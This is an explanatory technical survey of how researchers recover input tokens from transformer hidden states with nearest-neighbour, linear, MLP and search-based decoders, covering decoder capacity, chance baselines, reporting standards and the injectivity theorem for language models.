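# Recovering input tokens from transformer activations with linear and MLP probes: decoder capacity and what high recovery shows

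## Hidden states, tokens and decoders: what is being measured

A transformer language model converts each small piece of text into a list of numbers, then revises those lists many times before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, often test how much of the original text survives these revisions by training a small program to recover the text from the numbers. Whether recovering most of the pieces correctly shows that the model still holds and uses the text at that stage depends on what input the program receives, how many possible answers there are, and how many pieces the program could have gotten right without the numbers.

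### Tokens and hidden states

Tokens are strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Some are whole words and others are fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, show that Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Llama-2-7b's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, the later Llama-3-8b's has about 128,000, and OpenAI's GPT-2's has exactly 50,257.

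A token's number is only a label, so the model uses it to look up a vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary token. In the largest GPT-2 each row holds 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the input vector to layer l, Fₗ(hₗ) is the update that layer computes, and hₗ₊₁ is the output vector. The hidden state, also called the residual-stream activation, is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

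If each word in "The dog bit the man" is one token, "bit" has the same row in the embedding matrix as it does in "a bit of luck". Attention is the part of a layer that adds context. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the hidden states at some positions and writing a transformed version into the hidden state at another. After a layer or two, the vector at "bit" can therefore contain information about the dog. In GPT-2, Llama and most current language models, information moves between positions only from left to right, so the vector at "man" can draw on all five words and the vector at "The" only on itself. (These are called decoder-only models, a sense of "decoder" unrelated to the one used below.) In BERT, an older Google model used in much of the early work on token recovery, information moves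 in both directions.

The original embedding may not stay recoverable from the running total, even though every layer only adds to it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. More generally, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the hidden state is a plain sum of the layers' contributions, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of the ones before it. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a simple decoder can separate the embedding from the later contributions, so whether it can has to be measured.

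### Probes

Here, a decoder is any procedure that takes hidden states and outputs a guess at the input tokens. A probe is a small decoder that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change.

Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, they trained a separate classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's hidden state. The matrix W has one row for each possible answer, so multiplying it by h and adding the constants b gives each answer a score, which softmax turns into a probability. They compared the probes to thermometers placed around the network, and trained them without altering the network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still uses a linear probe as its first baseline.

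Alain and Bengio also found that their linear probes improved with depth, a result that matters for token recovery. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block they tested. This happened even though, by the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one. A linear probe's accuracy depends on how easily the probe can use the information in a layer, not on the total amount. To illustrate this, they compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw file data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger.

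In most probing work, human annotators supply the right answers, for example by marking each word as a noun or a verb. Token recovery needs no annotators because the right answer for each hidden state is the input token itself, so any text can serve as training data. Before the first layer, the hidden state comes directly from the token's row of the embedding matrix, so we would expect the probe's score to start near perfect and fall with depth. A fall could mean that the token's identity is no longer in the hidden state, or that it is still there in a form this particular probe cannot read. The score alone cannot distinguish between the two.

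### Same position, neighbour, whole sequence

"Recovering the tokens" covers at least three tasks of very different difficulty.

In same-position recovery, the decoder receives the hidden state at one token, such as "bit" in "The dog bit the man", and should output that token. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) called this token identifiability and measured it in BERT. Its decoder maps the hidden state to a vector and picks the closest input vector in the same sentence, so here it would choose among five candidates. Feucht and colleagues' probes chose from the whole vocabulary. Both results are reported as accuracy, but the candidate sets differ in size by a factor of thousands.

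Neighbour recovery starts from the same hidden state, at "bit", but the target is now "dog". The embedding of "bit" does not show that "dog" appears in this sentence. A correct answer therefore means either that attention carried information about "dog" to this position or that the decoder guessed well, since dogs are often the subject of "bit" in English text. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every layer and for each offset from three tokens back to one token ahead. In a left-to-right model, the probe for one token ahead can only be predicting, because no information about the following word can have reached "bit". In BERT, information can reach "bit" from the words on both sides.

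Sequence recovery means reconstructing the whole text in order, so the decoder must distinguish "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". The difficulty depends on how many hidden states the decoder gets. If it has one from every position, it can work from left to right. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden text "a b". The decoder runs the model on a, b and c separately and compares each result with the observed hidden state at the first position. Only a matches, so it then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results at the second position. The procedure relies on the model being injective, a theoretical property meaning that different inputs never produce the same hidden state. It also requires running the model during decoding,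 whereas an ordinary probe does not need the model after training.

A decoder given only the hidden state at "man" must recover all five words from one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) trains a six-layer transformer as the decoder, which receives the last token's hidden state from halfway up GPT-2 Small and predicts the entire text up to that point. A high same-position rate is very weak evidence about whether one hidden state is enough to recover the whole text, because it shows that "man" can be recovered from the hidden state at "man" without testing whether "dog" can be recovered from it too.

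### Recovering the input and predicting the output

The logit lens, the best-known way of turning hidden states into words, tends to show an early version of the model's prediction rather than the input token. A language model is trained to predict the next token at each position, so at "bit" the input is "bit" and the correct output is "the". The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the unembedding matrix, which the model itself applies only at the end to give every vocabulary token a score.

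In GPT-2, the lens almost never showed the input token, even in early layers, and nostalgebraist concluded that the model does not "keep the inputs around". An addendum softened this conclusion after ranking all 50,257 tokens by score. The input token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, much higher than expected by chance, and the rare word "plasma" kept its rank strikingly well.

A commenter on the post proposed a different test, training a linear model to reconstruct the input from the activations, either one model for all layers or one for each, and checking whether its accuracy rises or falls with depth. The commenter also suggested comparing the learned matrix with the embedding matrix, which might show whether the input survives only indirectly, through the prediction it leads to, or in directions that have little effect on the output.

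The proposal addresses a limitation of the logit lens, which reads every layer with the same unembedding matrix. The post describes how this could fail. A model might rotate its vectors at each layer without losing any information, and the lens would then output nonsense. A trained linear map could undo the rotation. The unembedding also isn't designed for reading inputs, and Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting it to be the inverse of the embedding. The lens's output also varies between models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for two other language models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

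Their own tuned lens applies a learned linear map and a constant for each layer before the unembedding. They trained it to match the model's final output distribution, although mechanically it is nearly a token probe. Its success is therefore evidence about when the prediction forms, and its training does not reward recovering the input tokens. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses lenses to choose which activations to probe, and finds the newer Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, more reliable for this than the logit lens.

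### Scores, and what counts as chance

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the decoder ranks the correct token highest. The recovery rate is this accuracy on held-out text, which the decoder did not train on. Top-1 accuracy ignores confidence. If the correct token is "bit", a probe that gives it a probability of 0.9 and a probe that gives it 0.3 both count as correct, as long as every other token has a lower probability. Cross-entropy accounts for confidence by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and here the first probe scores about 0.1 and the second 1.2. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both scores for its token probes at each layer.

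The strict score for whole texts is exact match, the share of texts in which every token is right. It falls quickly with length. If a decoder gets 95% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it recovers about 60% of ten-token texts perfectly and fewer than 1% of hundred-token texts. Real errors are not independent, because a left-to-right decoder that gets one token wrong has the wrong context for every later token. Scores that give partial credit can be much higher for the same run. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2 and got 66.9% exactly right, with an average character-level similarity of 0.918. With a faster setting on Wikipedia text, only 10% of the prompts were exactly right, but the similarity was 0.711.

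These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. For token recovery, the chance level depends first on the number of candidate tokens. A random guess among the five words of the example is right 20% of the time. In Brunner and colleagues' data, where a sentence averaged 58 tokens, a random guess among a sentence's tokens would be right a little under 2% of the time, and over GPT-2's full vocabulary it would be right about once in 50,000 tries. A probe that spreads its probability evenly over that vocabulary has a cross-entropy of 10.8 nats.

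Blind guessing is too weak a baseline because language is predictable. Always answering with the most common token beats it by a wide margin, and knowing one neighbouring word helps far more. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use a single hidden state to predict the tokens a model would produce further ahead. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, got 20.1% of them right at the nearest of those positions. Their best method more than doubled that, but only the margin over the bigram model needs the hidden state to explain it. Neighbour recovery needs the same kind of comparison, and so does sequence recovery, where a decoder trained on English text can complete a stock phrase from a fragment. Similarity scores also need a baseline above zero, because two unrelated English sentences share many letters.

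### Recoverable, and used

The rest of the subject concerns two questions. The first is which decoders, if any, can recover the input token from a hidden state. A linear probe, a larger network and a search that runs the model itself can produce three different results from the same hidden state, so the decoder must be specified. The second is whether the model uses what the decoder recovered, meaning that changing it would change the model's later computation.

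A high recovery rate shows that a probe can decode the input tokens from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov traces the problem to training the model and the probe in separate steps, since the model's original task plays no part in training the probe. Probes can even succeed on untrained networks. Alain and Bengio put probes on an image network with random weights and found that its layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a similar result for a small transformer that works out single digits of a number in a given base. Linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities of the textbook method almost perfectly, accounting for 96% of the variance in some of them, but a substantial part of that was already decodable before training.

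## How the decoders are built and how large they are

A token probe, or decoder, uses a hidden state to score each candidate token and outputs the token with the highest score. Designs differ mainly in how many parameters researchers fit to data, from none to more than half a billion. Decoder capacity is the range of mappings from hidden states to tokens that a decoder can fit. It depends on the decoder's form, its number of parameters, its training data and its regularisation, meaning any penalty that keeps the weights close to a default during training. A decoder with more capacity can reach a high recovery rate in more ways, some of which have little to do with how the model stores the token.

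### Decoders with nothing to train

The simplest decoder compares the hidden state h with the input vector eᵥ of every candidate token v and picks the closest:

v̂ = argminᵥ ‖h − eᵥ‖

Brunner and colleagues used this as their baseline, once with Euclidean distance and once with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The method recovers the correct token only if the hidden state is still closer to that token's input embedding than to any other candidate's.

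A second option is to use a decoder that the model already has. BERT is pretrained to restore tokens that have been hidden or replaced in a text, so the correct output at each position is the original token there, whereas in GPT-2 it is the next token. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) took BERT's pretrained output layer, a classifier with one hidden layer that had been trained only on hidden states from the last layer, and applied it to the hidden states from every earlier layer. With no further training, it recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers of most models they tried. The exceptions were the larger version of BERT and layer 0, the embeddings before any layer has changed them.

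The output layer fails at layer 0 because of a mismatch between the vectors and the decoder, even though the token's identity is certain to be present there. The logit lens can have the same problem. For the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", the output layer got "bittersweet", "lyrical" and "elements" right at layer 0 but turned "and" into the fragment "trix" and "of" into "fine". A nearest-neighbour lookup would not have made these mistakes. The errors look different at layer 12, the last layer, where "bitter" became "sad". The output layer was trained to fill gaps from context, and here it produced a plausible substitute. Some of its correct answers may also be good guesses.

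It is less clear why the method works. Kao and colleagues suspected that most layers produce hidden states with similar distributions. To test this, they duplicated layers without retraining. A version of ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) still allowed about 80% recovery when extended to 50 layers. They doubted that residual connections alone explain the result, since both sizes of BERT have them and only one scored well. The training objective probably matters too. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about its own input token. In a model trained like BERT, the amount fell with depth and then rose again in the top two layers, while in a next-token model it decreased.

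A decoder that needs no additional training can still be complex. BERT-base's output layer has about 24 million weights, most of them shared with the embedding matrix. The search that Nikolaou and colleagues use requires no training, but it runs the entire model.

### Linear decoders, small and large

A learned matrix W can undo a consistent change such as a rotation, and the decoder then looks the result up in the embedding matrix:

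scoreᵥ = eᵥ · (Wh + b)

W is a square matrix with sides equal to the width of the hidden state. For BERT-base, whose width is 768, it has 589,824 weights. Brunner and colleagues left out the constants b, while *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* includes them and scales all vectors to the same length so that only direction matters.

The alternative is Alain and Bengio's softmax classifier, with a row of weights uᵥ for every token in the vocabulary:

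scoreᵥ = uᵥ · h + cᵥ

Both decoders are linear. The first is a special case of the second in which the row for token v must be Wᵀeᵥ, because eᵥ · Wh equals (Wᵀeᵥ) · h. All its rows therefore come from one shared matrix, W. In the second decoder, each row can be set independently, so the number of weights is the vocabulary size times the width.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes that learn a separate row of weights for each vocabulary token. For Llama-2-7b, one probe has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), slightly more than all of GPT-2 Small. For Llama-3-8b, which has the same width but 128,256 tokens, one probe has 525 million. They trained one probe for each of five offsets at 34 depths, so the full set for Llama-2-7b has about 22 billion weights, roughly three times as many as the model itself. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* trains six-layer transformers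 to reconstruct whole texts. These have 57 million parameters for GPT-2 Small and 75 million for Mistral, which is as wide as Llama-2-7b. Both have fewer parameters than a single linear probe for Llama-2-7b.

A low-rank softmax needs fewer weights because it first compresses the hidden state to r numbers, so each token's row has only r weights. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in its token probe, using principal component analysis to keep at most 200 dimensions. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it can discard other directions that the probe needs to distinguish tokens. *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the possible loss, although it compresses vectors for a text generator rather than a probe. A fixed decoder recovered 94.4% of tokens from full 768-dimensional BERT vectors and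 89% from versions compressed to 256 dimensions. The paper suggests that the compression removed details such as rare words and parts of words.

The last design is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It passes the hidden state through a layer of hidden units with a nonlinear function σ before the output:

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Brunner and colleagues gave their MLP 1,000 hidden units and an output of width 768 for lookup, which takes 1.5 million weights. They made the hidden layer wider than the hidden state to avoid a bottleneck. A version with 3,072 units took longer to train and had no benefit. An MLP can also have one output per vocabulary token.

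These are the trained weights for each design, leaving out the constants:

| Design | Number of weights | BERT-base | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour, or the model's own output layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear map, then lookup | d² | 0.59 million | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, then lookup | 2,000d | 1.5 million | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |
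| Low-rank softmax, r = 200 | 200(d + V) | 6.3 million | 7.2 million | 26.5 million |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, then softmax | 1,000(d + V) | 31 million | 36 million | 132 million |
| Softmax with free rows | dV | 23 million | 131 million | 525 million |

Here d is the width and V is the vocabulary size. For both Llama models, the free-row linear probe is about four times as large as the MLP that ends in a softmax, so the probe in a claim like "even a linear probe recovers the tokens" may be the largest decoder in the table.

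### The coverage ceiling

Free rows have another problem, which is that training has to supply every one of them. When a probe trains on cross-entropy, each example moves the row for token v in proportion to

(1 − pᵥ) h if v is the correct token, and −pᵥ h if it is not,

where pᵥ is the probability the probe gave to v. A token that never occurs in the training text is never correct, so training only ever pushes its row away from the hidden states. The probe will almost never output that token, however clearly the hidden state encodes it. The recovery rate therefore has a ceiling, which is the share of test positions whose token also occurred in training.

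Feucht and colleagues trained on 428,000 positions from the Pile, a large collection of English text. That is an average of three or four positions for each of Llama-3-8b's 128,000 tokens, but some tokens are far more common than others. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common token appears 1/n times as often as the most common, a sample of this size would contain only about half of the vocabulary, and about 8% of positions in new text would hold a token missing from the sample. For Llama-2-7b, which has 32,000 tokens, about 1.4% of positions would hold a missing token. Real frequencies don't follow the law exactly, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a probe could score several percentage points lower on Llama-3-8b even if both models preserved their tokens equally well.

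The ceiling is the same at every layer, so it cannot by itself make recovery fall with depth, but it could exaggerate a fall. A decoder row fitted to three examples of a token may be good enough in early layers, where the token's hidden states are nearly identical, and fail in later layers, after context has spread them out.

Embedding lookup largely avoids the ceiling. The row for a token absent from training is Wᵀeᵥ, where eᵥ comes from the model and W is learned from the tokens that did occur. If the layers transform rare tokens much as they transform common ones, the decoder can output a token it never saw in training. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) applies a similar idea to number tokens. Its best probe scores each number against a fixed set of sine waves, which lets it decode numbers outside its training set. Splitting the data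 by token, so that no test token appears in training, would test for this ability. A free-row probe would score close to zero on such a test at any layer.

### What else moves the score

The set of tokens a decoder chooses from can affect its accuracy more than anything in the table. An average input in Brunner and colleagues' data has 58 tokens. If a decoder ranked the correct token above a random wrong one 999 times in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would pick the correct token from those 58 about 94% of the time. Over BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, about 30 wrong tokens would on average outrank the correct one. So the 93% accuracy Brunner and colleagues report at the last layer, with a linear map and cosine similarity, does not show how accurate the same map would be over the full vocabulary.

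Brunner and colleagues' candidate set is small, but it is harder to choose from in one respect, because many words appear in it twice. Each input consisted of two sentences that were often paraphrases of each other, and BERT's input vectors include position, so the decoder has to pick the right occurrence of a repeated word. Position could also be a shortcut, since a decoder that could read it from the hidden state would not need to identify the word. Brunner and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. A decoder that searches the embedding matrix instead cannot use this shortcut, because the matrix's rows contain no positions.

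What a decoder learns depends on the loss it is trained to minimise. Squared error, ‖Wh − e‖², trains the map W to reproduce the correct token's input vector e from the hidden state h. If a hidden state is equally compatible with two tokens, the average of their vectors minimises the expected squared error, and the nearest candidate to that average may be a third token. Cosine loss ignores vector length but can still average directions. Brunner and colleagues got better recovery with cosine loss than with squared error and conjectured that BERT stores token identity mostly in the angle of its vectors. Cross-entropy over the candidates trains the decoder to rank the correct token above the others, which is what top-1 accuracy measures.

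Two linear probes can give very different results on the same activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and tried to read the first digit of its answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. A probe that computed a single number, w · h + b, and rounded it did badly at every layer. Another linear probe, which had a row of weights for each of the ten digits and was trained on cross-entropy, reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. The digits appeared to lie around a circle. No single direction puts ten points on a circle in order from 0 to 9, but ten rows can each point towards one of them. Someone who tried only the first probe might have concluded that the digit wasn't linearly decodable.

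Hidden states from the same sentence share context, so if some are used for training and others for testing, a decoder can do well by learning which words go with that context. Brunner and colleagues split their data by sentence pair, which kept paraphrases together. Longer texts need a split by document because an unusual name tends to recur throughout an article.

Regularisation can strongly constrain a decoder or have almost no effect. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* initialises W as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and adds a penalty of λ‖W − I‖² for moving away from it, with λ set to one millionth. At a width of 4,096, changing every entry of W by 0.01 would add less than 0.002 to the loss, whereas guessing tokens at random would give a cross-entropy of more than 10. The penalty therefore constrains W very little. The identity initialisation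 and the modest training set, at most about 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, probably do more to keep the map simple.

A training set ten times as large might well have noticeably raised the share of tokens that Brunner and colleagues recovered with their MLP at layer 11. They trained it on 50%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the training data and recovered 74%, 80%, 81% and 82% of test tokens. They took the flattening as a sign that more data would help little, but the full training set was only about 15,000 positions, and the step from 80% to 100% is a third of a doubling. The two points gained in that step amount to about six points per doubling, not far below the eight points gained between half and all of the data.

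Results from very small training sets are hard to interpret. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that runs a model's first layers on the user's machine and sends the hidden states to a server. The paper tests whether an MLP can recover the tokens from those states, using about 1,100 pairs of hidden state and token, with a fifth held out. Accuracy was about 44% after four local layers and 35% after eight, but it varied by 10% either way between runs, so the difference may be noise. The paper presents these figures as a lower bound, with higher accuracy expected from 10,000 or more samples.

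The text being recovered can matter as much. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing privacy attacks on split models, one attack on GPT-2 recovered every token in clinical notes written from templates, but only 64.94% of tokens in code and 63.25% in Wikipedia text. The baseline also changed with the text, since templates are easy to guess.

### When an MLP should beat a linear map

A linear decoder can output a token only if that token's hidden states stick out from those of other tokens in some direction. Suppose that "bit" the verb and "bit" the noun form two separate clusters, with the hidden states of "chewed" between them. Any row of the decoder's weight matrix that scores both clusters highly also scores the middle highly, so the decoder will confuse "bit" and "chewed". An MLP can avoid this by assigning different hidden units to the two clusters and combining them at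 the output.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a number's remainder after division, by 10 for instance, can be read from its embedding. They proved that embeddings can contain an arbitrarily strong repeating pattern of the right period even though no linear classifier does appreciably better than chance, because numbers with different remainders alternate along the same line. This also happens in practice. An LSTM, an older type of network, showed a stronger pattern of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes succeeded only on the transformer.

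An MLP probe can also outperform a linear one by computing the answer itself instead of reading out what the model computed. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and applied three kinds of probe to the hidden state at the equals sign. The probes predicted digits of the answer rather than input tokens, but the comparison still applies because all three used the same vectors. The linear probe had 2,560 weights, and the MLP, with 64 hidden units, had about 17,000. The third, a circular probe, projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, which takes only 512 weights.

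The three probes mostly agreed, with the MLP slightly ahead, but there were two exceptions. One was a model that received whole numbers and wrote its answer one digit at a time, starting with the units. At the equals sign it needed only the units digit, and the linear probe decoded the tens and hundreds digits at close to chance at every layer. The MLP decoded them above chance in the two middle layers but not in the last. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the MLP's capacity. By the middle layers the hidden state can contain both numbers to be added, and an MLP can learn to add them, at least partly, while a linear probe can't reproduce the way a digit wraps round from 9 to 0. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if the model briefly computed the tens and hundreds in a nonlinear form and then discarded them.

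The other exception was a model that both read and wrote whole numbers. It got about 85% of the sums exactly right, and the linear probe could recover its digits, but the circular probe could not. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that this model doesn't arrange digits in a circle. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the circular probe had matched an MLP with roughly 250 times as many weights. A very small probe can therefore be enough if it has the right shape, but with the wrong shape it can miss information that a linear probe recovers.

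Sun and colleagues also tried to check whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, MLPs recovered the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the answer succeeded only in much later layers. They argued that probes able to add would have succeeded as soon as the inputs were available. However, the answer probes trained on only 560 problems, which may be too few to learn addition, and this weakens the argument.

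With enough training data, an MLP's score may reflect what the MLP can calculate from the input more than what the layer represents. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compared linear probes with 128-unit MLPs under identical training settings, on models that forecast quantities such as electricity use. For properties like volatility, the MLPs scored highest at the embedding layer, before any transformer layer had run. According to the paper, they reversed the input step and calculated the property from the raw data. An MLP has more scope for such calculation when it recovers neighbouring tokens, because it can combine several weak clues about the context into a guess, than when it recovers the token at the same position, which is itself the input.

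More flexible probes do not always score higher. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP with two hidden layers scored higher than logistic regression on the early layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but lower on word-count vectors. An MLP that scores no higher than a linear probe may just be poorly trained.

### What a report of a recovery rate must state

Two papers can both report 90% recovery and have measured quite different things. To make such a number interpretable, a report needs to give:

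- The vector the decoder receives. The token probe in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* takes the update that a layer adds, not the hidden state. A low score there could mean only that the layer didn't write the token again.
- The decoder's formula and number of trained weights, along with any parts borrowed from the model.
- The candidate set, and how many guesses count. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) accepts a word among the top five outputs. It tried values from 1 to 20 and found that larger values raised the scores but left the shape of the curve across layers much the same.
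- The loss, the starting weights, the regularisation and the rule for stopping.
- The number of training positions, how many different tokens they contain, and what share of test positions hold a token from that set.
- The kind of text, and whether the split was by position, sentence, document or token.
- The tokenizer, which fixes both the vocabulary and what counts as one correct answer. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning in language models and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens, while 83 of the others compared models that split them differently.

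## Theory: what must be recoverable, and by what kind of decoder

A theorem shows that almost every left-to-right model gives different texts different hidden states, so when a probe misses some tokens, the hidden state almost certainly still determines them. The main question is therefore what kind of decoder can recover them. Information theory provides a definition of what a limited decoder can extract, and simple geometry suggests that a linear decoder needs very little of a token's original vector to identify the token.

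### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Softmax, the common activation function GELU and the usual form of layer normalisation all qualify. ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
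- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Any set of weight settings with zero volume then has zero probability.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two prompts s and s′ and the squared distance between their last hidden states, as a function of the weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

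The prompts collide exactly where g is zero. Since g is built from analytic functions, it is analytic too. A polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting one. Similarly, an analytic function of many variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

So we only need to find one weight setting that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off every layer's update, which leaves only the last token's embedding and position vector. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head to copy the first differing token into the last position. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weight settings that fail to separate at least one pair still have zero volume in total.

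The probability of a collision stays at zero during training. Each gradient descent step is an analytic function of the weights, and apart from exceptional points it can't flatten a region of positive volume into one of zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, so they have zero probability of landing in the bad set.

The theorem concerns the last token, but it covers every position. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "bit" in "The dog bit the man" is the same as the last hidden state of "The dog bit". So in principle, each hidden state determines its own token and all the tokens before it.

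von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately. For a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights, or collisions occur only on a set with no volume. The embeddings before the first layer are an example of the former, since "bit" has the same vector after "The dog" as after "The man".

Such a collision can persist through every layer. Llama and many other recent models encode position by rotating the vectors that set the attention weights, rather than by adding position vectors to the embeddings. If such a model is given the prompts "a" and "a a" with no start marker, attention at the last position averages identical vectors, so the result doesn't depend on how many there are or how they are weighted. Both prompts therefore have the same last hidden state at every layer. Llama's tokenizer normally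 prevents this by putting a start marker before the text.

### Why injectivity is no sign of learning

The theorem holds even before training, so a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, still maps different prompts to different hidden states.

Injectivity doesn't require a transformer. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that all of BERT's hidden states are distinct, and noted that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would be distinct too. Suppose a table assigns an independent random vector to every prompt. Each vector identifies its prompt exactly, but a probe trained on some of the prompts could do no better on new ones than guess from token frequencies, because one prompt's vector contains no information about another's. Injectivity guarantees that a function from hidden states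 to tokens exists, but that function could be as irregular as this table.

For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reserves the word "invertible" for models whose inverse is computationally feasible to find and perform. Słowikowski and Majewski likewise treat it as settled that a single correct answer exists for GPT-2, and consider the difficulty to be computing it.

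Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give an example of this difficulty, though they used a model's outputs rather than its hidden states. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and tried to recover the instruction from the numbers. They proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other instruction fits the numbers as well. Yet seven existing search methods did not produce an instruction naming the animal in any of their 20 runs. The paper's own method, which optimises vectors and then asks the model to put them into words, did so in 18 of 20.

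### Collisions and near-collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text, and compared the last hidden states of all 5 billion pairs. No pair in any of the six models was closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, extended each one with every vocabulary token in turn, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

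These tests matter because the theorem assumes exact real numbers. A computer stores weights on a finite grid, which has zero volume, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to any stored model. Von Strauss points out that the theorem also excludes common training practices such as clipping large gradients and updating weights at low precision.

Some of the distances were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The closest pairs in early layers are probably prompts that end in the same token, since attention has added little context by then. If so, the small distances make it harder to recover the preceding words, but not the final token.

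Distances between hidden states determine how much noise a decoder can tolerate. von Strauss defines the margin m as the smallest distance between any two hidden states in a set of prompts. If noise moves every hidden state by less than m/2, no two can collide. Beyond m/2 they can, because noise could move the closest pair to their midpoint. Rounding each of the d coordinates to a grid with step δ moves a hidden state by at most √d · δ/2, so rounding is safe if

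δ < m/√d

At a width of 4,096, the margin must therefore exceed 64 grid steps. Von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per coordinate. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, where the safety condition failed.

Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights, to 4 and 8 bits. They found no collisions, and the minimum distances increased. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, whereas rounding the hidden states merges nearby outputs.

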